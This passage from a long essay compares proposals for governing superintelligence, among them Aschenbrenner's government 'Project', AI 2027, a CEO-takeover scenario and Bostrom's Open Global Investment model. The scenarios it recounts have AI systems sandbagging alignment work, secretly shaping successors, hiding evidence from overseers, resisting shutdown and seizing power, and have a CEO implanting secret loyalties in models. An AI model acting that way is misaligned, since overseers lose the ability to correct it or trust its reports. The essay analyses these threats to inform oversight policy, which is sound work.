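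This arrangement would give private companies an unusually large role by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. American companies help make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved, partly because it would have to appropriate trillions of dollars and partly as a check on the executive. He suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

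The comparison with Boeing overlooks important differences. The Pentagon can often choose between competing contractors, and a contractor that objects to a policy can still sell to airlines. After the merger there would be one supplier and, at least at first, one dominant customer, so the companies' private status would do little to make them independent.

Aschenbrenner expects the arrangement to loosen once the world has stabilised, with companies developing civilian uses of superintelligence while the government keeps the military ones. He compares this to Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and later used the technology in the 707 airliner, and to the private nuclear power plants that followed the government's bomb. Patel asked what "later on" would mean when the government already had superintelligence. The question is fair, because the government of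 the 1950s still needed Boeing's engineers and factories, while a government with superintelligence might not need anyone's. Aschenbrenner describes the return to private development as the natural path, but doesn't say who could insist on it.

He also considers some version of The Project inevitable, because he thinks no government would let a startup hold a decisive weapon. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers electricity as a counterexample. Every tank and missile factory depends on it, yet private inventors developed it and private companies still supply most of it. Much the same is true of steel, explosives and computing, which governments buy from private companies. I find this persuasive for technologies that spread widely, but less so for one that might let a single company overthrow the state, which no steelmaker was ever in a position to do.

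### Doubtful competence, trusted institutions

Aschenbrenner has much more faith in the American government's accountability than in its competence. He expects it to respond late and clumsily, as it did to Covid, when Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of officials dismissing the danger. His other example is the atomic bomb. Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter in 1939. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and a full-scale effort began only that December. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year.

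Aschenbrenner is "not confident" that a government project could handle the safety decisions he describes. He calls its competence perhaps the most important unknown, and complains that hardly anyone is working out how to organise such a project. He clearly rates the state above the companies only on security, where it has decades of experience with nuclear weapons and spies.

Aschenbrenner is far more certain about accountability. He calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who defended institutions that had survived long use. He argues that American courts, elections and constitutional limits have restrained the government for more than 200 years, through several technological revolutions, and that generals refuse illegal orders. But he says the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to November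 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

Aschenbrenner's trust in democratic government underlies the phrase "regardless of the Administration" in Situational Awareness. His case for concentrating AI development in The Project, the government-led effort he predicts, rests mostly on this trust and on his distrust of companies, because he can't promise that The Project would be run well.

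In the two-probability model, a mediocre government project is worth having only if the alternative is worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that The Project has a 0.5 chance of keeping control of its AI. Suppose also that separate companies have only a 0.4 chance of keeping control, because of racing and theft, and then a 0.7 chance of accountability, meaning that nobody uses the AI to seize power. The chance of a good outcome without a merger is 0.28, and The Project does better if its own accountability is above 0.56. If the companies' chances are instead 0.6 and 0.9, their chance of a good outcome rises to 0.54, which The Project can't match even with perfect accountability.

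Patel accepted much of the distrust of companies but wanted to apply it equally to the government. He said he would worry about a chief executive with a year's lead in superintelligence, and just as much about Donald Trump, whom he considered the most likely president in 2025, having the same AI. Aschenbrenner answered by comparing track records. Patel replied that American institutions had nearly broken several times and that dictatorship is closer to the historical norm. Aschenbrenner responded that the institutions had nevertheless held.

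Two centuries of constitutional government are certainly better evidence than one boardroom crisis, but the comparison isn't quite fair to companies. A company's board is only one of the checks on it. Courts, regulators and police also restrain companies, and all of these belong to the state. If the state runs the project, they have to restrain the government they are part of. Aschenbrenner could reply that the police couldn't restrain a company with superintelligence. He may be right, but then he needs to explain why the courts could still restrain a president who had it.

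Patel suggested a middle course in which several companies continued their work, the government helped with security, and each company had to consult the president's national security adviser before a major training run. He also argued for waiting, since nationalisation is hard to reverse. Aschenbrenner agreed that nobody would nationalise the companies before the situation was clear, but expected the government to act too late rather than too early. His main objection to the middle course was that somebody would have to use the AI for military operations. He asked whether Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centres. This is a strong reason to keep offensive operations in government hands. But a government can command an air force that buys aircraft from several manufacturers, and controlling offensive operations doesn't obviously require it to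 merge the companies that train the models either.

### The nuclear analogy

Aschenbrenner's best answer to the fear of a government takeover is that the government already has the means to carry one out. The American military could kill nearly every civilian in the country. Presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945, and none has become a dictator. The country relies on a single chain of command governed by laws, rather than giving private companies or the fifty states their own arsenals to keep presidents in check. He considers the government's possession of the most powerful weapons an enormous civilisational achievement, because it lets people settle disputes in court instead of by fighting.

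Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied directly in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He said there is no serious concern that a president could use the nuclear arsenal to become dictator, because a president could hardly threaten to bomb cities that voted the wrong way. He argued that nuclear weapons are for use against enemy nations, whereas superintelligence would be effective at everything, including domestic politics.

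A commenter on *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had made a similar argument, adding that nobody can bomb the world into a personal utopia. A ruler needs a working country, which bombs can only destroy, while an obedient superintelligence could keep the economy running even during a general strike. Even *America's Superintelligence Project*, which supports strong government involvement, distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons in this way. The Harrises note that the operators of nuclear weapons choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch. People can ask an AI for almost anything in ordinary language, so somebody would have to check the requests as well as control access with codes and keys.

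Kokotajlo also noted that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident on its own soil, whereas he thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A government can assume that nuclear weapons will do what their commanders order, but it would have to establish this for AI systems before relying on a similar chain of command.

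I think the reply defeats the analogy with the bomb, but Aschenbrenner could use the army as a better analogy. Soldiers with rifles are extremely useful in domestic politics, and armies in many countries have taken power. The American army has been able to do this for generations but hasn't. This is evidence that institutions can restrain a force that would be effective at home, and Kokotajlo's point about nuclear weapons doesn't count against it.

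An army, however, can't seize anything unless many of its people cooperate. Patel observed that an armed population is hard to subdue, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Aschenbrenner answered that the government could use nuclear weapons on the whole country. That would leave it with nothing to govern, which is the same point Kokotajlo made.

### Courts and officers in an automated government

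Aschenbrenner argues against putting chief executives in charge of advanced AI partly because they could stage a coup without their employees, whose work AI would be doing. The same concern applies to presidents, because if AI replaces soldiers and officials, there may be no one left to refuse an illegal order.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse. Officials can also obstruct orders by working slowly or asking for written instructions. These delays make large bureaucracies frustrating, but they also limit how quickly a leader can impose an unlawful policy, a limit that personally loyal AI would remove.

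Courts are vulnerable too, because judges depend on others to carry out their rulings. Forethought's earlier report on AI-enabled coups describes a scenario in which a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and has it prioritise presidential directives, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the judiciary, under pressure, allows the automation to continue. If a court later ruled against the president, the only staff available to enforce the ruling might be AI systems built to follow the president's instructions.

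As a remedy, Aschenbrenner proposed in the podcast that developers make AI systems follow the constitution, as the military expects its officers to. This could work, and it might even improve on human officers. Thousands of copies of one well-trained model would all refuse the same illegal order, whereas a human army always contains some officers who would obey. But if the training went wrong, or if somebody tampered with it, all the copies might obey. A human army is less exposed to this risk because each officer decides separately.

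The remedy also depends on unfinished technical work. The Forethought post notes that supporters of "law-following AI" still have to settle which laws a system should obey and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them. The constitution is often ambiguous when a president and a court disagree.

My main doubt is about who would train the AI. In The Project, the executive branch would oversee the people who decide what the AI must refuse. A president who didn't respect the constitution would presumably want those refusals loosened, so "regardless of the Administration" is too strong. American institutions might well restrain an automated government, but only if, before the automation, Congress and the courts had secured a say in the training and a way to inspect the resulting AI.

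Forethought proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of government AI use, with automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or special courts. AI could be easier to audit than human officials, since it can write down its reasoning as it works and other AI systems can read the record. Congress would need technical staff, access to classified systems and probably capable AI of its own, but at present it often lacks both the access and the capacity. Congress's power over money would help most at the beginning, while The Project still needed trillions of dollars, so Congress would be wise to make these safeguards a condition of the first appropriation.

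### Other designs for a government-led project

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris share Aschenbrenner's fear of China and his low opinion of the companies' security, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion about existing institutions. They write that the checks and balances on which American democracy depends "simply fall apart" when faced with superintelligence, and they imagine a political appointee, in office for four years, who ends up with more power than any leader in history. They still prefer an American project to a Chinese one because it could at least have public oversight, while a Chinese superintelligence would in practice belong to Xi Jinping. This argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the American project would be less dangerous than the Chinese one.

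*America's Superintelligence Project* gives the government a narrower role than the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists whom the Harrises consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. The companies would therefore do the technical work. A department, probably Energy, would supervise them at a high level but closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would pay for much of the development and receive profits from models that were safe to sell. Government money would go to the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

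Several people representing different parts of the project, such as strategy, security and control, would have to approve its major decisions. If the AI became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question it alone, in case it talked them into something. Overseers would speak directly to researchers, because some companies use their policy staff to filter what the government hears.

The Harrises also acknowledge a conflict that Aschenbrenner mostly passes over. Good oversight requires more people to know what the project is doing than good security allows. Every security measure in Aschenbrenner's plan that isolates the researchers also makes it harder for Congress to learn that something is wrong. The Harrises want checks in place from the start but admit that nobody has experience designing them for a project like this.

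Hastings-Woodhouse describes the safety measures in more detail. One model for the expert board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from the same party. The Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, so Hastings-Woodhouse would make the AI board's decisions binding. A supermajority would have to approve each important step, including the start of training, the first internal use of a new model and any large expansion of its permissions. The project would also set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up its research, so that human reviewers could keep up.

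A single project has an advantage here because it can set one threshold for pausing and stick to it, without worrying that a less careful American company will overtake it. But Hastings-Woodhouse expects that these rules would effectively delay AGI until researchers had much better ways to test and control it, whereas Aschenbrenner wants The Project to build AGI fast and to use its lead for caution only when that lead is large enough. The board would then face the political pressure not to pause.

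That pressure could also distort the facts the board relies on. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inflated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the people who assess China's progress separate from those who build the AI. The plan limits the board to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to others, and the wider danger of concentrated power is largely outside its scope.

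In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders favour government control for a different reason. They argue that the two companies should become public agencies if they fail financially. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the computing as a utility, like water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and to America's long record with national laboratories and supercomputing centres. When they wrote, failure was only a possibility, and both companies had filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

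Aschenbrenner trusts the American government to command AI as a weapon, while Schneier and Sanders want it to provide AI as a public service. They think a public laboratory would answer to citizens instead of shareholders, and would make its models open and useful rather than race to build larger ones. The government could not follow both plans. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, an open laboratory would be a disaster because China could copy everything, but the secrecy he wants would prevent the public from seeing what its own laboratory was doing, which would defeat the purpose of Schneier and Sanders's plan.

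Some readers of the essay objected that the current administration would not run such laboratories for the public good. Schneier and Sanders have less reason to worry about this than Aschenbrenner does, because they regard the leading models as near-commodities, with free rivals only a few months behind, and dismiss AGI as a fanciful goal. A badly run laboratory with an ordinary product would waste money and perhaps spread propaganda, and voters could replace the people responsible. AI progress in 2026 makes that dismissal of AGI hard to accept. If their public laboratories did produce superintelligence, ordinary congressional oversight would be the main check on the president's control of it.

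## A private company as leader: AI 2027

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of AI before superintelligence arrives. In *AI 2027*, the government steps in late and takes only partial control. OpenBrain, the fictional American company in the lead, is still a private firm when it builds an AI that outperforms every human at AI research. Officials join its management only after a newspaper reports that this AI may be working against its developers.

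AI 2027 puts a private company, the fictional OpenBrain, in the lead because that seemed likely to the AI Futures Project, whose authors hope the scenario never happens. At publication they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. The case for or against OpenBrain as the leader depends much less on the year than on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research.

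### Who knows about the AI

In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its algorithmic research. The company's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other computers and avoid detection if it tried. OpenBrain decides not to release the model yet, officially for safety, but also because it wants to concentrate on using it for its own research.

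About 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, according to the AI Futures Project's notes to the scenario. Of the 200 who work at OpenBrain, 140 work on making AI more capable and only 10 work on alignment. The 50 people outside the company are government officials, including 15 from the White House. Several of the 250 are spying for China, often under coercion, so the Chinese government probably knows more about Agent-2 than Congress does.

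This secrecy leaves the executive branch as practically the only body that could stop OpenBrain. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. OpenBrain therefore works hard to stay on good terms with the White House, which can also help it by cutting bureaucracy, overriding state laws and perhaps slowing its competitors.

The president has the power to intervene but little independent advice. In February, his staff give him options ranging from doing nothing to full nationalization. He defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn that nationalization could destroy what makes the company valuable, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. In August, he wonders whether the AI is on his side. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient, though its own researchers cannot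 verify this.

American allies know even less. OpenBrain agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only releases outside the company as deployment, so the British government isn't told about models OpenBrain uses only internally. In July, rival companies push for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support. It responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing a cheaper, weaker model to the public.

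Employees are the remaining check, but tighter security against Chinese espionage weakens it. In May, everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their positions because of fears that they might become whistleblowers, which removes some of the people most likely to report a danger inside the company.

### Researchers who find the problem

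In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers are reasonably competent. By September 2027 the company runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which can do a year's worth of algorithmic research in a week. Agent-4 has come to care about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. It secretly plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve its own goals instead of the company's.

The researchers and their older AI, Agent-3, find that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it. Noise should normally make a system worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Each result could be a false alarm, but together they worry the alignment team enough to circulate a memo.

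The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The executives take the proposal seriously, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is only two months behind. They have also long assumed that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says the AI is dangerous.

This portrayal may be too generous to real companies, or too harsh. The AI Futures Project thinks it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, and is unsure how much effort or expertise the leading company would put into looking. The scenario depends on researchers who are skilled enough to find a problem but lack the authority to stop work over it. Less skilled researchers would not have produced the memo that leads to the debate.

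A two-month lead is a very large advantage in capability when AI research moves this fast. In August, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at DeepCent, so two months is worth roughly two to four years of research at the ordinary pace. But the humans who have to decide whether Agent-4 is safe still have only two months, and they need several days to check what even Agent-3 does in one day.

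Poor security is one reason the lead is so short. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February, and DeepCent uses it to speed up its own research. A company that protected its models better could pause for longer without losing its lead. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it wanted. Security that might work would slow the companies down relative to their competitors. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, but it fits the scenario's assumption that a company in a race will underinvest in security.

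Because its lead is short, OpenBrain would risk losing it by pausing alone. A joint pause with China would avoid this risk, and China has good reasons to want one because it is behind. China's approaches to American diplomats in August fail because the White House would rather extend the American lead than negotiate. The pressure on OpenBrain therefore comes partly from what American leaders want, and a more cautious president could relieve some of it even if the company's technology did not improve.

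Keeping the models secret may protect them from theft, but in this scenario it also makes them harder for OpenBrain to align and control. Outside experts can't look for flaws in a model they don't know exists, so the work falls to about ten alignment researchers at OpenBrain, who mostly have to trust the company's own tests.

### The Oversight Committee

In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. Allies discover that the Americans have been showing them obsolete models, and European leaders call for a pause.

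The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's growing power, expands the company's contract to create the Oversight Committee, which includes several government employees alongside the company's leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense protests by the company's employees.

It is unclear why the protests work. Most of OpenBrain's human staff stopped being useful for research in June, so a strike would do less damage than at an ordinary company. The White House may still need the few experts who can manage the AI, or may just want to avoid another public fight. Either way, employees who might have restrained the chief executive end up protecting the chief executive from the government.

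The Committee is a weak form of accountability because it manages the company as well as overseeing it. The AI Futures Project points out in its summary that the Committee's members from OpenBrain and the government would lose a lot of power if research slowed down. The worried researchers ask the Committee to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

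### Two endings from one vote

The scenario splits into two endings at this meeting. In one, the Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other, public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment tip the vote 6–4 in favor of slowing down and reassessing.

The AI Futures Project does not consider the two endings equally likely. It wrote the "race" ending first, as the most plausible continuation, and then looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from the same starting point. It found this second ending, "slowdown", harder to write and describes the technical assumptions behind it as optimistic.

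In the race ending, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and the warning signs disappear, but the misalignment remains. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 learns what evidence would alarm the Committee and keeps its members from seeing any. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while he is winning. Agent-5 gradually gains influence over the government and the army, and in 2030 its successor kills nearly everyone.

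Formal oversight exists throughout this ending. Committee members have the authority to stop the AI for several months, but all their information comes from systems that Agent-5 can manipulate. Adding more officials wouldn't have helped much without a trustworthy way to examine the AI.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating through their shared memory, then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five and reduces groupthink. The researchers question isolated copies, which contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. This gives the Committee enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

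The company replaces it with Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English, so the researchers can read what it is planning. Safer-1 is much less useful, speeding up research by a factor of 20 instead of 70. The researchers use what they learn from it to train Safer-2, which has the intended goals.

OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, and by December DeepCent has caught up. Computing power saves the American project. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national security, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. The five companies' leaders cooperate because they get places in the merged project.

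The best argument for concentration in *AI 2027* is that the merger lets a project that has chosen caution recover from the delay, which several separate companies might not have managed. But this benefit depends on the Committee's earlier vote for caution. If the Committee had voted to continue and then merged the companies, Agent-4 would have received the extra computing power.

Even in this ending, OpenBrain takes a large gamble. When the superintelligent Safer-4 arrives in April 2028, AI systems have written most of the safety tests and most of the arguments that it is safe. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind, and Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

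### Who controls the aligned superintelligence

After the merger, the Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. A few people in the new leadership fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because researchers who can read an AI's reasoning would probably notice a hidden loyalty in it. Readable reasoning is therefore a safety technique that makes a secret plot harder, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that better control of AI will help would-be dictators. This protection weakens with Safer-3 because humans can no longer fully follow its reasoning.

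The Committee also adopts rules to stop its members from plotting against one another. All members must approve any change to the AI's written principles. The AI gives the Committee's formal orders priority over those of any individual, and refuses to help with unapproved changes to the goals of future AI. Every member can read the records of what the others ask the AI.

These rules would make it hard for one member to betray the rest, but they don't protect the public from the Committee as a whole. In May 2028, the government releases a superhuman model with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. Committee members argue about how much the AI should help with the presidential election before agreeing to give both major parties equal access. Some agree on principle, but the threat that somebody might talk to the press also contributes to the decision.

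The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The vice president, who is running to succeed the president, answers that Congress would be much too slow, and wins easily. The next few years bring cures for many diseases and an end to poverty. The AI Futures Project writes that the aligned superintelligence gives senior company and government officials "power over the fate of humanity".

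An appendix to the scenario considers what these officials do next. If some want to share power, they can alert Congress or the press. A divided Committee couldn't use the AI for only one side, so Congress might have enough influence to demand control, and power could eventually return to the public. But other members might fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes. With a superintelligence to advise them, they would also have an easier route to permanent power than anyone in history. The AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible and thinks the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves by 2028, before outsiders noticed.

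In the two-probability model, the slowdown ending settles *c*, since humans keep control of the AI. It leaves *a*, the chance that nobody then uses the AI to seize power, almost entirely open. Readers who find the ending reassuring are trusting ten to twenty people whom the story barely describes. The authors credit the good outcome partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles". They do not recommend this path, and in 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 instead, as Axios reported.

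### A chief executive who takes over

The slowdown ending assumes that the government steps in before anyone has captured the AI. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a scenario developed with the AI Futures Project, drops this assumption. It follows OpenBrain's chief executive in the summer of 2027. The chief executive wants a good future for humanity but also likes being in control, and expects the government to nationalise or regulate the company soon. Using an AI that never refuses a request, the chief executive gets around the company's weak internal oversight and makes its next models secretly loyal.

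The president creates the Oversight Committee a little later, and the chief executive formally loses much of his or her decision-making power. This makes no difference, because the AI advising the Committee already serves one of its members. The AI then helps persuade the government to merge the American AI projects. Leaders of the rival companies are suspicious and get permission to inspect the AI, but their own AI is too weak to find anything. The chief executive eventually rules from behind the scenes, while the president and Congress keep their titles.

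The Committee and the merger also appear in the slowdown ending, where they help to save humanity. Here the Committee provides false reassurance and the merger eliminates the last competitors. The two measures can help only if somebody can first establish whom the AI obeys.

The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2% to 20%. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one half would therefore get 1% to 10% overall. In the two-probability model, the guesses cap *a* at between 0.80 and 0.98, and counting presidents, generals or groups of conspirators would lower the cap further. The guesses also cover futures in which several companies are close together, so the team would presumably give a higher figure for a company as far ahead as OpenBrain.

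These are guesses, and the plotter succeeds only if several conditions hold. Developers must be able to give AI the goals they want, but nobody can have a reliable way to check what those goals are. The AI Futures Project admits some tension between these assumptions. One company must also have a commanding lead, and its chief executive must be willing to seize power. Kastner considers the story one of a few that seem about equally likely.

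One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation, for example through social media, could make such a takeover likely. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that it would multiply the odds by ten at most. If the odds were one to a thousand, they would rise to about one to a hundred, which is alarming but still far from likely. This guess covers only the political part of the story. The AI in the story also builds secret weaknesses into the army's weapons, which would give it other options.

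Misalignment could also deter a plotter. An AI that is loyal to the chief executive looks exactly like one that is using the chief executive and will turn on them later. Only someone unreasonably confident in the technology would take the risk, though people who rise to the top of AI companies may well be more confident than most.

The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently worried government could prevent this kind of takeover, and that this would be much easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends making companies disclose early on what they are doing, and later monitoring every employee, including the chief executive, in ways none of them can disable. Models used inside the company should follow the same rules as powerful models elsewhere, so that no executive has a private AI that will agree to anything. All of this would have to be in place before AI could hide its goals and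 shape its successors. In *AI 2027*, that means before the autumn of 2027, but the White House doesn't act until October.

### Two rivals one month behind

By early 2026, several real companies were competing closely for the lead, which made OpenBrain's comfortable margin look less realistic. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* told a version of the story in which two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind OpenBrain.

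The first difference is that the public sees powerful AI sooner. The companies need money to keep up, so they sell their models instead of hiding them. NeuroMorph releases one that tends to take shortcuts to a high score instead of doing what its users want, and four patients die as a result of its use at a hospital. The public is furious, the government increases its oversight, and NeuroMorph devotes more of its computing power to safety. Elaris then uses NeuroMorph's research to better align its own model, Elara-3.

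Davidson hoped one company's safety research would help the others in this way, but a commenter on the note about a single Western project doubted that competitors would share valuable secrets. The scenario illustrates Davidson's hope without adding evidence for it.

Having several models also gives the government a choice. When a leak reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned, the White House has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. The results are unclear because Agent-4 is more intelligent and good at casting doubt, but the president shuts it down anyway. This is easier for him than for the Committee in *AI 2027* because the country still has Elara-3. The government then merges OpenBrain into Elaris and puts 20% of the computing power into alignment and control, compared with 3% at the original OpenBrain.

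Three projects therefore become one within about two months. Starting with several companies affects which AI becomes central but doesn't prevent concentration. A new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders takes charge here too, although the United States offers its closest allies votes on a few of the most important decisions.

More AI systems also create more ways for things to go wrong. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. After its shutdown, it spreads to other countries by promising to protect them from American domination. War nearly breaks out before the AI systems make a deal. Humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of the resources in space, and the two misaligned systems take the rest.

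This outcome falls between two assumptions in the earlier table, that any one failure is fatal and that any one success rescues everyone. Elara-3 has truth and human support on its side, and access to far more computing power. The misaligned systems can threaten harm, break laws and act without permission. They might win despite having fewer resources if attack is much easier than defence in even one important area, such as biological weapons.

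The scenario is a poor test of how the number of companies affects the outcome, because Kokotajlo also made alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent, and allowed Agent-4 to resist being shut down. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gives up, which he now considers a flaw. He finds the new scenario's events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

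It also gives little weight to the main drawback of close rivals. The author agrees that a tighter race pushes companies to neglect safety, but OpenBrain already used only 3% of its computing power for alignment in the original story, so competition could hardly make the neglect much worse. A leader that initially devoted 30% to alignment would have far more to lose from two rivals a month behind. The case for diffusion looks stronger here partly because the single leader in the comparison was so careless.

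No one at the three companies tries to seize power either, so the scenario doesn't show whether rivals would stop a plot like the one Kastner describes. A commenter on the takeover story asked the AI Futures Project for a scenario in which two or three companies are equally capable but only one or two have power-hungry leaders. The commenter also suggested a version in which the president is the plotter, and another in which the members of the Oversight Committee fight among themselves.

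## Companies answerable to shareholders and the state: Open Global Investment

OpenBrain ends up answering to a committee of executives and officials. In Nick Bostrom's 2025 model, Open Global Investment (OGI), the leader is also a private company, but investors around the world own it, and the host government regulates it without taking it over. Bostrom thinks the model may be most useful as a reason to resist proposals, such as nationalization, that would move AI development further from OGI.

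Bostrom does not say whether one company should lead or several, because that depends on whether the benefits of competition matter more than the room a single leader would have to slow down for safety. If a single leader seemed safer, the government could license only one company or push the others to merge with it, but the company would stay in private hands and open to foreign investors.

### What the model requires

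The first of the model's five parts is wide international shareholding. Individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (which invest on behalf of governments) would buy shares in the leading company, called AGI Corp in Bostrom's one-company example. He would encourage even rival powers to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit all of humanity would also own a significant portion.

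AGI Corp would also need protection against expropriation, meaning the seizure of the company or of its investors' stakes. The US government could promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom adds physical obstacles in case promises aren't enough. The company could keep some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. Several countries could also share a remote off switch. For example, nine countries could each send the American data centres a signed message at regular intervals, and the machines would run only while at least four messages arrived. It would take six countries withholding their messages to shut the machines down, and they could do so until the United States respected their rights.

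Under stronger corporate governance, the board would meet more often than usual and have its own resources for internal oversight. The company might also register as a public benefit corporation, which would give its directors more freedom to put a stated mission ahead of profit. The host government would provide a framework for responsible development. It could vet staff, block unsafe products and halt work on more advanced models until the company met its standards. Where countries could agree, they could add international agreements such as arms control treaties or common safety rules.

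The protection against expropriation could interfere with the safety rules. A government that halted training for a year might wipe out much of the company's value, and foreign investors could regard this as a form of expropriation. Bostrom also suggests keeping model weights abroad. If another government seized them in protest, it could continue the training that the United States had stopped.

### Profits and votes

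In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and class C might go to founders and other key parties.

Suppose AGI Corp has 1,000 shares, of which 800 are class A, 195 are class B and 5 are class C. These shares carry 800 + 1,950 + 5,000 = 7,750 votes.

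| Owner | Shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 5 class C | 0.5% | 64.5% |
| Investors from allied countries | 195 class B | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Chinese investors | 200 class A | 20% | 2.6% |
| Everyone else | 600 class A | 60% | 7.7% |

The Chinese investors get a fifth of the profits and almost no say in decisions, while the founders can outvote everyone else combined. This could help in diplomacy, because the United States could offer a rival a large financial interest without giving up control of a sensitive technology. But a company can also have millions of owners around the world and still answer to a few people. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, so the allocation of votes would matter at least as much as the number of shareholders.

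### Why a shareholder might stop racing

Bostrom hopes that rivals who profit from the leader's success will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. In an interview with Gulan Media, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he describes Chinese investors buying shares in American AI companies and Americans buying shares in Chinese ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this might achieve. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, and a rival country that races has a 30% chance of overtaking the leader. Racing also raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 40%, and a catastrophe would leave nobody with any profit. A rival with no shares can expect 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18 from racing and nothing from staying out.

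If the rival owns 20% of the leader, it can expect 0.9 × 20 = 18 from staying out and 0.6 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) = 26.4 from racing. The rival still does better by racing, but the advantage of racing has fallen from 18 to 8.4. It would stay out if its chance of overtaking the leader were below 12.5%, or if racing raised the chance of catastrophe above about 59%. Bostrom does not make this calculation, but he reaches a similar conclusion. He says that shareholding is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals give up their projects at present, but that it might make the difference if racing were clearly extremely dangerous.

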